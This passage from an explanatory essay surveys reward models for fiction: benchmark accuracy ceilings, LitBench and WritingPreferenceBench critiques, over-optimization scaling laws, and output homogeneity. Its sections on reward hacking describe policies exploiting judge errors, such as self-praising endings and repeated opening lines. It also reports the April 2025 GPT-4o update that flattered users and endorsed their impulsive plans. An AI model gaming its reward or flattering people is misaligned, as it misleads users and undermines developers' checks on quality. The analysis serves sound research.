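- Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than $d^2$. The average of $d$ is therefore at least 0.30, and the best accuracy is at least 65 percent. It is exactly 65 percent if readers are unanimous on 30 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest.
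- The average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which is 0.548. The best accuracy is therefore at most 77.4 percent, which requires readers to split about 77 to 23 on every pair.

The ceiling is thus at least as high as the rate at which readers agree, and a reward model that matches that rate may still have room to improve. In the test on news summaries described earlier, labelers agreed with one another 66.9 percent of the time, so the ceiling was between 66.9 and 79.1 percent. The reward model scored 66.5 percent, which could have been more than 12 points below the ceiling.

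The ceiling also depends on how researchers make the labels. If readers split 77 to 23 on every pair and the label is the majority vote of three readers, a perfect reward model matches that label 87 percent of the time. Dropping the pairs on which readers disagree raises the ceiling further, up to 100 percent if only unanimous pairs remain. A reward model's accuracy can therefore look higher on one dataset than another simply because its labels are cleaner.

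In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators compared a small language model's responses from before and after training, and were unanimous on 70.8 percent of comparisons. In each of the others, one of the three pairs of annotators still agreed, because there were only two options. Two annotators therefore agreed about 80.5 percent of the time on average, which puts the ceiling between 80.5 and 89 percent. These comparisons were probably easier than most, because the trained model's responses won 70.5 percent of the time.

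### Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people answer prompts with short stories and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. The 43,827 training pairs use stories from before 2023, and the 2,480 test pairs use later ones.

Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25 percent. The longer story still won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The corrections for posting time and length both mattered. A small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the posting-time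 correction, levelled off at 65 percent accuracy. One trained without the length correction levelled off at 70 percent and usually preferred the longer story.

The best reward model, a Bradley–Terry classifier with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner in 78 percent of test pairs. A generative reward model that only named the winner did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was the best judge without special training, at 73 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 70 percent, and two small open models reached 58 and 60 percent. When the researchers trained generative reward models to write out their reasoning first, copying rationales from GPT-4.1, their accuracy fell to 72 percent.

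The 78 percent figure can't be compared with the ceiling for predicting a single reader's choice, because it is based on vote totals, which combine many readers' choices. Suppose 55 percent of readers prefer story A to story B. A reward model that picks A will match a random reader's choice only 55 percent of the time, but it will match the majority vote of 101 random readers about 84 percent of the time.

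Someone who upvotes one Reddit story may never have opened the other, so the votes aren't comparisons. Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that people vote for personal and social reasons. Small vote totals are noisy too. The rules allow a pair in which one story has 14 upvotes and the other has 10. If two equally appealing stories each attracted 12 votes on average, independently of each other, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 5, so a four-vote lead is weak evidence that one story is better. Some of the 22 percent of pairs that the best reward model got wrong may have unreliable labels.

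Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on individual readers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. The workers chose the story the model had ranked best 57 percent of the time and the other story 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

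The 57 percent result is modest, given that these pairs had the widest gaps in reward model score that could be found. But this test differed from the first in using individual choices rather than vote totals, AI-generated stories rather than human ones, and crowd workers rather than Reddit users. If readers split 58 to 42 on every pair, no model could exceed 58 percent accuracy. If most readers agreed on each pair, the same result would mean that the reward model had picked the wrong story for many prompts. We can't tell which is the case from the 57 percent figure alone.

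### Trained annotators

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) object to Reddit votes because the votes mix quality with popularity and timing. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs and is meant to test taste alone. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from eulogies to fantasy stories. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

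Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. They had first spent eight hours learning the scoring guide, partly by practising on 50 examples and discussing their disagreements. A score of 3 meant a response was creative enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses didn't differ greatly in length.

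The length matching seems to have been loose. In English, the lengths of the preferred responses have a standard deviation of 1,801.9, compared with 593.4 for the rejected ones, so the length differences within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least 1,200. Length could therefore still help a reward model predict which response the annotators preferred.

The scores for the seven reward models, all published in or before 2025, don't support a contrast as sharp as the one Ying and colleagues draw. Their main claim is that sequence classifiers average 52.7 percent accuracy and LLM judges 53.9 percent, while generative reward models that reason first reach 81.8 percent.

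| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |

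The 81.8 percent score comes from one model in one language. The three generative models average 67 percent in English and 62 percent in Chinese. In English, two of them score no higher than RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier. The two smaller generative models each have 7 billion parameters and reason before answering, but their English scores differ by 25 points. Something other than reasoning must account for most of the best model's lead.

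Ying and colleagues also describe the classifiers' average as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but one classifier, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6 percent. That is almost nine standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing, since the standard error with 1,200 pairs is 1.4 points. The average is low because it includes two scores of 46.8 percent, one of them from AceMath, a reward model built for mathematics.

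One of those two scores may also be a mistake. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma match to a tenth of a point in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Two reward models of different sizes from different developers are very unlikely to match so closely, so one set of results is probably a copying error. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has since reprinted the figures as Skywork-Gemma's.

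The researchers also warn that accuracy varies greatly between genres. AceMath, for example, scores 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 percent on Chinese role-playing. But of the 21 reward models and judges tested, 20 have Chinese poetry scores that are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only eleven pairs. AceMath would then have got two of eleven pairs right in poetry and eight of thirteen in role-playing. Someone guessing on eleven pairs would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, 6.5 percent of the time, so one or two such results among 21 models would be unsurprising.

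Ying and colleagues state that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language. With 51 categories, that would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, but the dataset has only 600. The reward models and the judges also seem to have been tested on different pairs. On Chinese non-fiction, the reward models' scores are consistent with a total of 47 pairs, while the judges' scores are consistent with 59. This makes the small difference between their averages hard to interpret.

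Chance does not explain all the variation between genres, however. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50 percent, and three of them got only four of the 23 pairs right (17.4 percent). A judge guessing at random would do that badly about once in 800 attempts. The judges evidently share a bias that conflicts with the annotators' preferences, although 23 pairs are too few to identify it.

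### Written reasoning and newer judges

Fein and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on the same pairs with and without written reasoning, so their experiment is better evidence about its effect than Ying and colleagues' comparison. They found that reasoning lowered accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *EnGRICH* that ordinary training may produce poor reasoning because a reward model that chooses between two responses can often reach the right verdict after a bad critique, and training then reinforces both. They used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to teach a second model what a good critique should mention. Rewarding the reward model for good critiques as well as correct verdicts improved its accuracy on seven benchmarks, including LitBench.

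*RMGAP* (2026) found that classifiers outperformed generative reward models on writing. Skywork-V2-Qwen3, a classifier, scored 67.7 percent, and a generative verifier scored 62.4 percent. *RMGAP* suggests that surface variation in long texts may make generative models less accurate. Together, these results don't establish that either design is better for judging writing. The training data and the underlying language model probably matter more.

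Newer general-purpose models have not clearly improved as judges. In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested several on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Qwen3-32B scored 63.9 percent with reasoning and 61.6 percent without. GLM-5.1 scored 59.1 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4 percent and GPT-5.2 52.7 percent. The standard error could be as high as 3.1 points, so GPT-5.2's score is consistent with guessing. In Ying and colleagues' earlier test on all the English pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7 percent and Doubao-1.5-Pro 68.7 percent.

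Judges' accuracy may also depend on the question they are asked. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared base language models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had received further training. Every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better. When asked which was more creative, only the two base models passed. Ying and colleagues told their judges to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, which may have lowered the judges' scores. Testing the same judges on the same pairs with a plainer question would show whether it did.

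### One story against three

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four stories. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The model has to rank the right story above three others, so 66 percent on StoryRMB is a better result than 66 percent on a test with only two stories to choose from.

The benchmark has 1,133 sets of stories, labelled in two ways. In 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models scored them. People ranked the stories themselves in the 230 sets where those four models disagreed strongly. For the other 394, people checked the ranking from the models' average scores and kept it if they couldn't decide. The remaining 509 sets contain one human story and three AI-generated ones. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best, asked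 annotators to confirm this, and dropped 91 sets they were unsure about. The annotators were students of English with bachelor's degrees.

GPT-4o scored 66.3 percent, the highest of the models that Xia and colleagues hadn't trained for the task. Grok-3 scored 62.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.8 percent. Most existing reward models did much worse, and several scored below 25 percent. A preference for AI-generated text would explain these low scores. A reward model that never picked the human story, and chose at random in the sets without one, would score about 14 percent. The lowest-scoring reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, scored 14.9 percent.

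The labels for the AI-only sets may partly reflect language models' preferences. In a separate check, an existing method that scores stories with a language model picked the labelled winner in 94 percent of the AI-only sets, but in only 54 percent of the sets with a human story. The models' role in the labelling could explain some of this gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. Even if all the method's errors on the AI-only sets fell on the 230 that people ranked, it would still have matched about 84 percent of those, although they were sets on which the four models had disagreed.

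Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models, called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. These included human stories with different numbers of readers, human stories paired with versions deliberately made worse with a language model, and AI-generated stories ranked by another language model. The model built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 percent on StoryRMB, and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 61.4 percent.

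The researchers first trained a reward model to prefer human continuations of a story to AI-generated ones, and it scored below 30 percent on StoryRMB. They suspect that it learned to recognize superficial differences between human and AI-generated language. To prevent this, they had language models write both continuations, and trained the reward model to prefer the one written with access to the human continuation.

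A second test relied less on language models' judgments. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and two people ranked them, with a third settling disagreements. The researchers then compared StoryReward's choice of story with another reward model's, and StoryReward's ranked lower in fewer than 30 percent of cases. This is good evidence that StoryReward picks better stories than its rivals by those annotators' standards, at least when one language model has written all the candidates.

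### Experts and general readers

These benchmarks measure different people's tastes. LitBench's labels come from Reddit users, whom Fein and colleagues describe as disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. WritingPreferenceBench's labels come from annotators who learned to score predictable writing below original writing, so preferring a predictable romance to a more original one would count as an error. StoryRMB's labels come from students and language models. A reward model trained on one group's labels may predict another group's choices poorly even if it has learned the first group's taste well.

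In an experiment with literary prose, expert writers and general readers had opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI-generated passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

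The table shows how often each group preferred the AI-generated passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the odds ratios the researchers report.

| Readers | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the experts' preference look stronger than it was. For quality, the ratio for prompted models is 0.13, which the researchers describe as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. But their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. The experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

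Experts and general readers disagreed about which kind of text was better. A score that always favoured the human passage over a prompted model's would predict an expert's judgment of quality 73 percent of the time, but a general reader's only 43 percent. No single score could predict both groups well on these pairs.

General readers were also much harder to predict, because they agreed with one another less. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted models' passages, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If the researchers calculated kappa in the usual way, two experts agreed about 77 percent of the time and two general readers about 55 percent. By the earlier formula, even a perfect reward model could predict at most 66 percent of general readers'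 choices and 87 percent of experts' choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but careless reading would also lower kappa. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because random choices wouldn't have consistently favored AI-generated passages.

The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations of 28 experts and 131 general readers in an experiment with the same design. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. Experts discussed the narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. General readers' preferences may therefore be easier for a reward model to learn from surface features of a text, even though their individual choices are less predictable.

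Most people who ask a chatbot for a story aren't experts, so general readers' labels represent them better than expert labels, which are a sensible standard for a literary magazine. But a score pooled across general readers describes few of them closely. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which Garbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to the votes of each of 115 people on a website that compares language models. The resulting rankings of the language models had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. With Elo, another rating method, the correlation was 0.43. The large difference between methods suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the statistics, perhaps because each person had cast too few votes.

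Experts' standards may not be stable either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them when they had preferred an AI-generated passage. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their criteria for good writing. Some came to define the purpose of writing by the process and intention behind it rather than by its aesthetic quality. A writer who changes her standards this way could choose differently between the same two passages, and a reward model trained on her earlier choices would then predict her new ones less well.

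## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but training changes the texts that the reward model has to score. When a kind of story gets high scores, the policy writes more of it, whether readers like those stories or the reward model scores them too high.

Suppose one story in 1,000 ends with a line about how moving it was, and the reward model scores such stories far above all others, although readers dislike that ending. Only 0.2 percent of random pairs include such a story, so the mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who uses best-of-$n$ sampling with 1,000 drafts will get at least one such story 63 percent of the time, and the reward model will select one. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because a policy can learn to end every story this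 way.

Over-optimization occurs when training raises a model's score but lowers its quality by another standard. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. The extra reward comes from "regions of the reward model that do not map to real usage".

### Measuring over-optimization

Detecting over-optimization requires a measure of quality other than the score being optimized, and collecting enough human judgments throughout training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and the researchers used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward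 models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which is the average of the log ratio in the penalty described earlier. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

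$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the training method. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and disappears at $d=a/b$, when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, but the researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

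Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and it did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

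Ordinary random error can't explain why the gold score falls. If a score is the true quality plus independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point of score comes with half a point of quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would keep rising. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the rare but very large error on stories that contain praise for themselves.

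A follow-up from September 2026 asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as independent draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy learns about them from $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of $K$ from the original model. They prove that its average gain in quality can't exceed

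$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Moving further than about $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched this pattern. But the prompts included code and mathematics, and the gold standard was again a reward model, with 70 billion parameters.

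*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a decline is possible. It calls a proxy "hackable" if some change of policy raises the average proxy score while lowering the average true reward. Suppose three endings have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. The model ranks them correctly, but if a policy that always writes the second ending switches to an even mixture of the first and third, its average score rises from 1 to 1.5 while its average true reward falls from 2 to 1.5.

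Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For complete responses to one prompt, this means the scores must have the right relative spacing as well as the right order, and comparisons between single responses are a poor guide to spacing. When a proxy is hackable, some change in policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when only a finite set of policies is available.

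### Accurate judges that train worse story writers

In the most detailed study of this problem in fiction, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs to serve as their gold-standard judge. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 percent of 1,000 other pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human stories and trained smaller judges, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, on the relabelled pairs.

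The experiment used two kinds of judge. One gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the reference judge's verdicts. The other reasoned in writing first and learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Each judge then trained a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the result before writing more. The reference judge rated the policies during training.

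The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on the fixed pairs of human stories, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained with the answer-only judge over the best policy trained with the reasoning judge. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
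|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points means the reference judge would prefer the answer-only judge's policy about 67 percent of the time. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. They don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

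In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460 under the reasoning judge that was training it, but fell by 301 points under the reference judge. The training judge would have preferred the stories from step 460 to those from step 320 about 72 percent of the time, and the reference judge only about 15 percent.

More training could also make a judge less useful. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. A version with 79.2 percent accuracy on fixed pairs trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent, so choosing between them by accuracy would have selected the worse one for training.

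Accuracy doesn't measure how much a judge's mistakes affect the policy. Misjudging two nearly identical drafts has very little effect, but consistently favouring one habit can change every story the policy writes. Raychev and colleagues also hypothesise that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that worked on human stories but failed on the policy's new ones. The experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods.

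Training on the score didn't always lead to over-optimization. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model raised the policy's best reference rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Those runs evidently stopped before more optimization became harmful, if it ever would have.

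No person judged any of these stories. The 79 percent agreement applies to stories by Reddit users, and the reference judge may be much less reliable on stories by a heavily trained policy. It is also an answer-only judge from the same model family as the others, so it may share quirks with the answer-only trainers. The researchers had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm or refute the main result.

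### Stories that people judged

People did compare the trained policy's stories in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Li, Lei and colleagues trained a generative reward model on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed. The reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3 percent of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1 percent for a Bradley–Terry classifier of the same size.

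The researchers then used the generative reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter policy to continue stories from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. On 300 new prompts, human evaluators preferred its stories to those of the model it started from by 72.4 percent to 17.5, with the rest ties. They also preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 59.1 percent to 25.4. When the researchers changed only the reward model, the policy trained with the generative model won 62.7 percent of comparisons against the policy trained with the classifier.

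Training a policy on a reward model that is wrong on almost a third of pairs can therefore still produce stories that people prefer. Here the more accurate reward model also produced the better policy, but it led by 14 points, and the other model was barely better than guessing. Raychev and colleagues' judges, by contrast, all predicted the reference well. Once a reward model is fairly accurate, a few more points on a benchmark may do little to help predict how well it will train a policy.

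Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which clearly helped in only some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks. One theoretical reason to expect it to help is that the limit Aouad and colleagues derive assumes developers choose the pairs before learning which responses are good. That limit no longer applies when developers compare the current policy's best stories, because they are using what they have learned. New comparisons also expose tricks such as the self-praising ending, because the policy now writes such endings often enough for labelers to see them.

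### The GPT-4o rollback

Fresh feedback doesn't help if the feedback measures the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

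OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user enjoyed an answer, so this case differs from a policy exploiting a reward model's random mistakes. Someone who shares a first poem may approve of extravagant praise at the time and later wish for honest criticism. A reward model could therefore predict the rating correctly and still guide the policy badly. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company had combined several changes and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

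### Why a score can't ask for variety

A policy that earns high ratings can still produce stories that readers would tire of quickly. Raychev and colleagues examined a 4-billion-parameter policy that had learned from the answer-only judge of the same size. At the stage of training that the reference judge rated highest, 94 percent of the policy's stories opened with the same line, even though the prompts differed. The reference judge received only two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect repetition across prompts.

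A score for single responses can't represent a preference for variety, because variety is a property of a set of outputs. In the earlier example of a coin toss between two endings, if ending A scores higher than B, the policy with the highest expected score always writes A. If they score the same, alternating between them scores no higher than always writing one.

The KL penalty is the only part of the usual training objective that favours a mixture. Averaged over the responses to one prompt, the objective given earlier is

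$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To prove the earlier formula for the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

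$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose readers like two endings, A and B, equally, and the original model writes each half the time. If the reward model scores them equally, the best policy keeps the even split. If the reward model mistakenly scores A 0.5 points higher and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A become $e^{0.5/0.1}=e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The best policy then writes A 99.3 percent of the time.

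A gap of 0.5 is a small mistake, since it means the reward model predicts a 62–38 split where the true split is 50–50. B appears in at least one story in ten only if the gap is at most $0.1\times\log 9=0.22$, which corresponds to a predicted split of about 55–45, and few reward models are that precise.

A larger $\beta$ would preserve more variety, but it would also weaken every useful correction the reward model makes. The penalty also preserves only the variety the original model had. If that model wrote A 90 percent of the time, and A and the alternative received equal scores, the trained model would still write A 90 percent of the time.

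### Rivers of time

Jiang and colleagues tested how much language models repeat themselves, using 100 queries from their dataset of open-ended requests. Each of the 25 models in their main results answered each query 50 times. The researchers converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8.

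Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern the "Artificial Hivemind".

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The original version reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A later version describes these more cautiously as two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture of the data.

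Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the finding of two clusters. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, behind sculptors and pickpockets. There were also many rarer comparisons. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

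This corrects the description, but the repetition looks just as severe. The rarer comparisons in the new data come mostly from five models that often listed several metaphors. Of the answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1 percent compared time to a river. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing repetition, because answers about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics the researchers tested.

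Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same query with answers to different queries, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to one query share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same query with different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. There is still repetition by this stricter standard, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

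Human answers would be a better baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually makes that comparison might just reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Neither study shows that reward models cause the repetition. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes, and leave the question open. A proper test would compare the same model's answers before and after training on a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a closer test by Kirk and others (2024), which found that RLHF reduces the variety of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Reward training is therefore probably one cause, but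 it is unknown how much of the preference for rivers comes from it.

### A taste for the typical

Preference data could reduce variety even without mistakes in fitting the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers have a "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text regardless of its other merits. They model it by adding a bonus to a response's true quality $q$ that grows with its probability under the original model:

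$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so training shifts probability from rare responses to common ones, even when all are equally good. Suppose the original model compares time to a river in 60 percent of its responses, a thief in 30 percent and a weaver in 10 percent. If all three are equally good and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, training squares the proportions and rescales them. The river's share rises to 78 percent, while the thief's falls to 20 percent and the weaver's to 2 percent.

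The bias behind this shift would be almost impossible to see in comparisons. The river metaphor scores only $0.1\times\log 2=0.07$ points higher than the thief, so labelers would prefer it 51.7 percent of the time instead of 50. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, labelers would still prefer the river only about 59 percent of the time, but its share after training would rise above 98 percent.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in an existing dataset of ratings for chatbot answers. Among answers to the same prompt that annotators had rated equally correct, those with a higher probability under a base language model tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Typicality bias predicts this, but more probable answers may also be clearer or better organized, even when they are equally correct. The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than literary merit.

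How strong the bias is in fiction probably depends on the labelers. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiments mostly mentioned flow and clarity, which would favour familiar prose. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators learned to score predictable writing below original writing, so a reward model trained on their labels could have the opposite bias. It could push the policy towards whatever those annotators regard as original until that writing became formulaic too.

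### Bringing variety back

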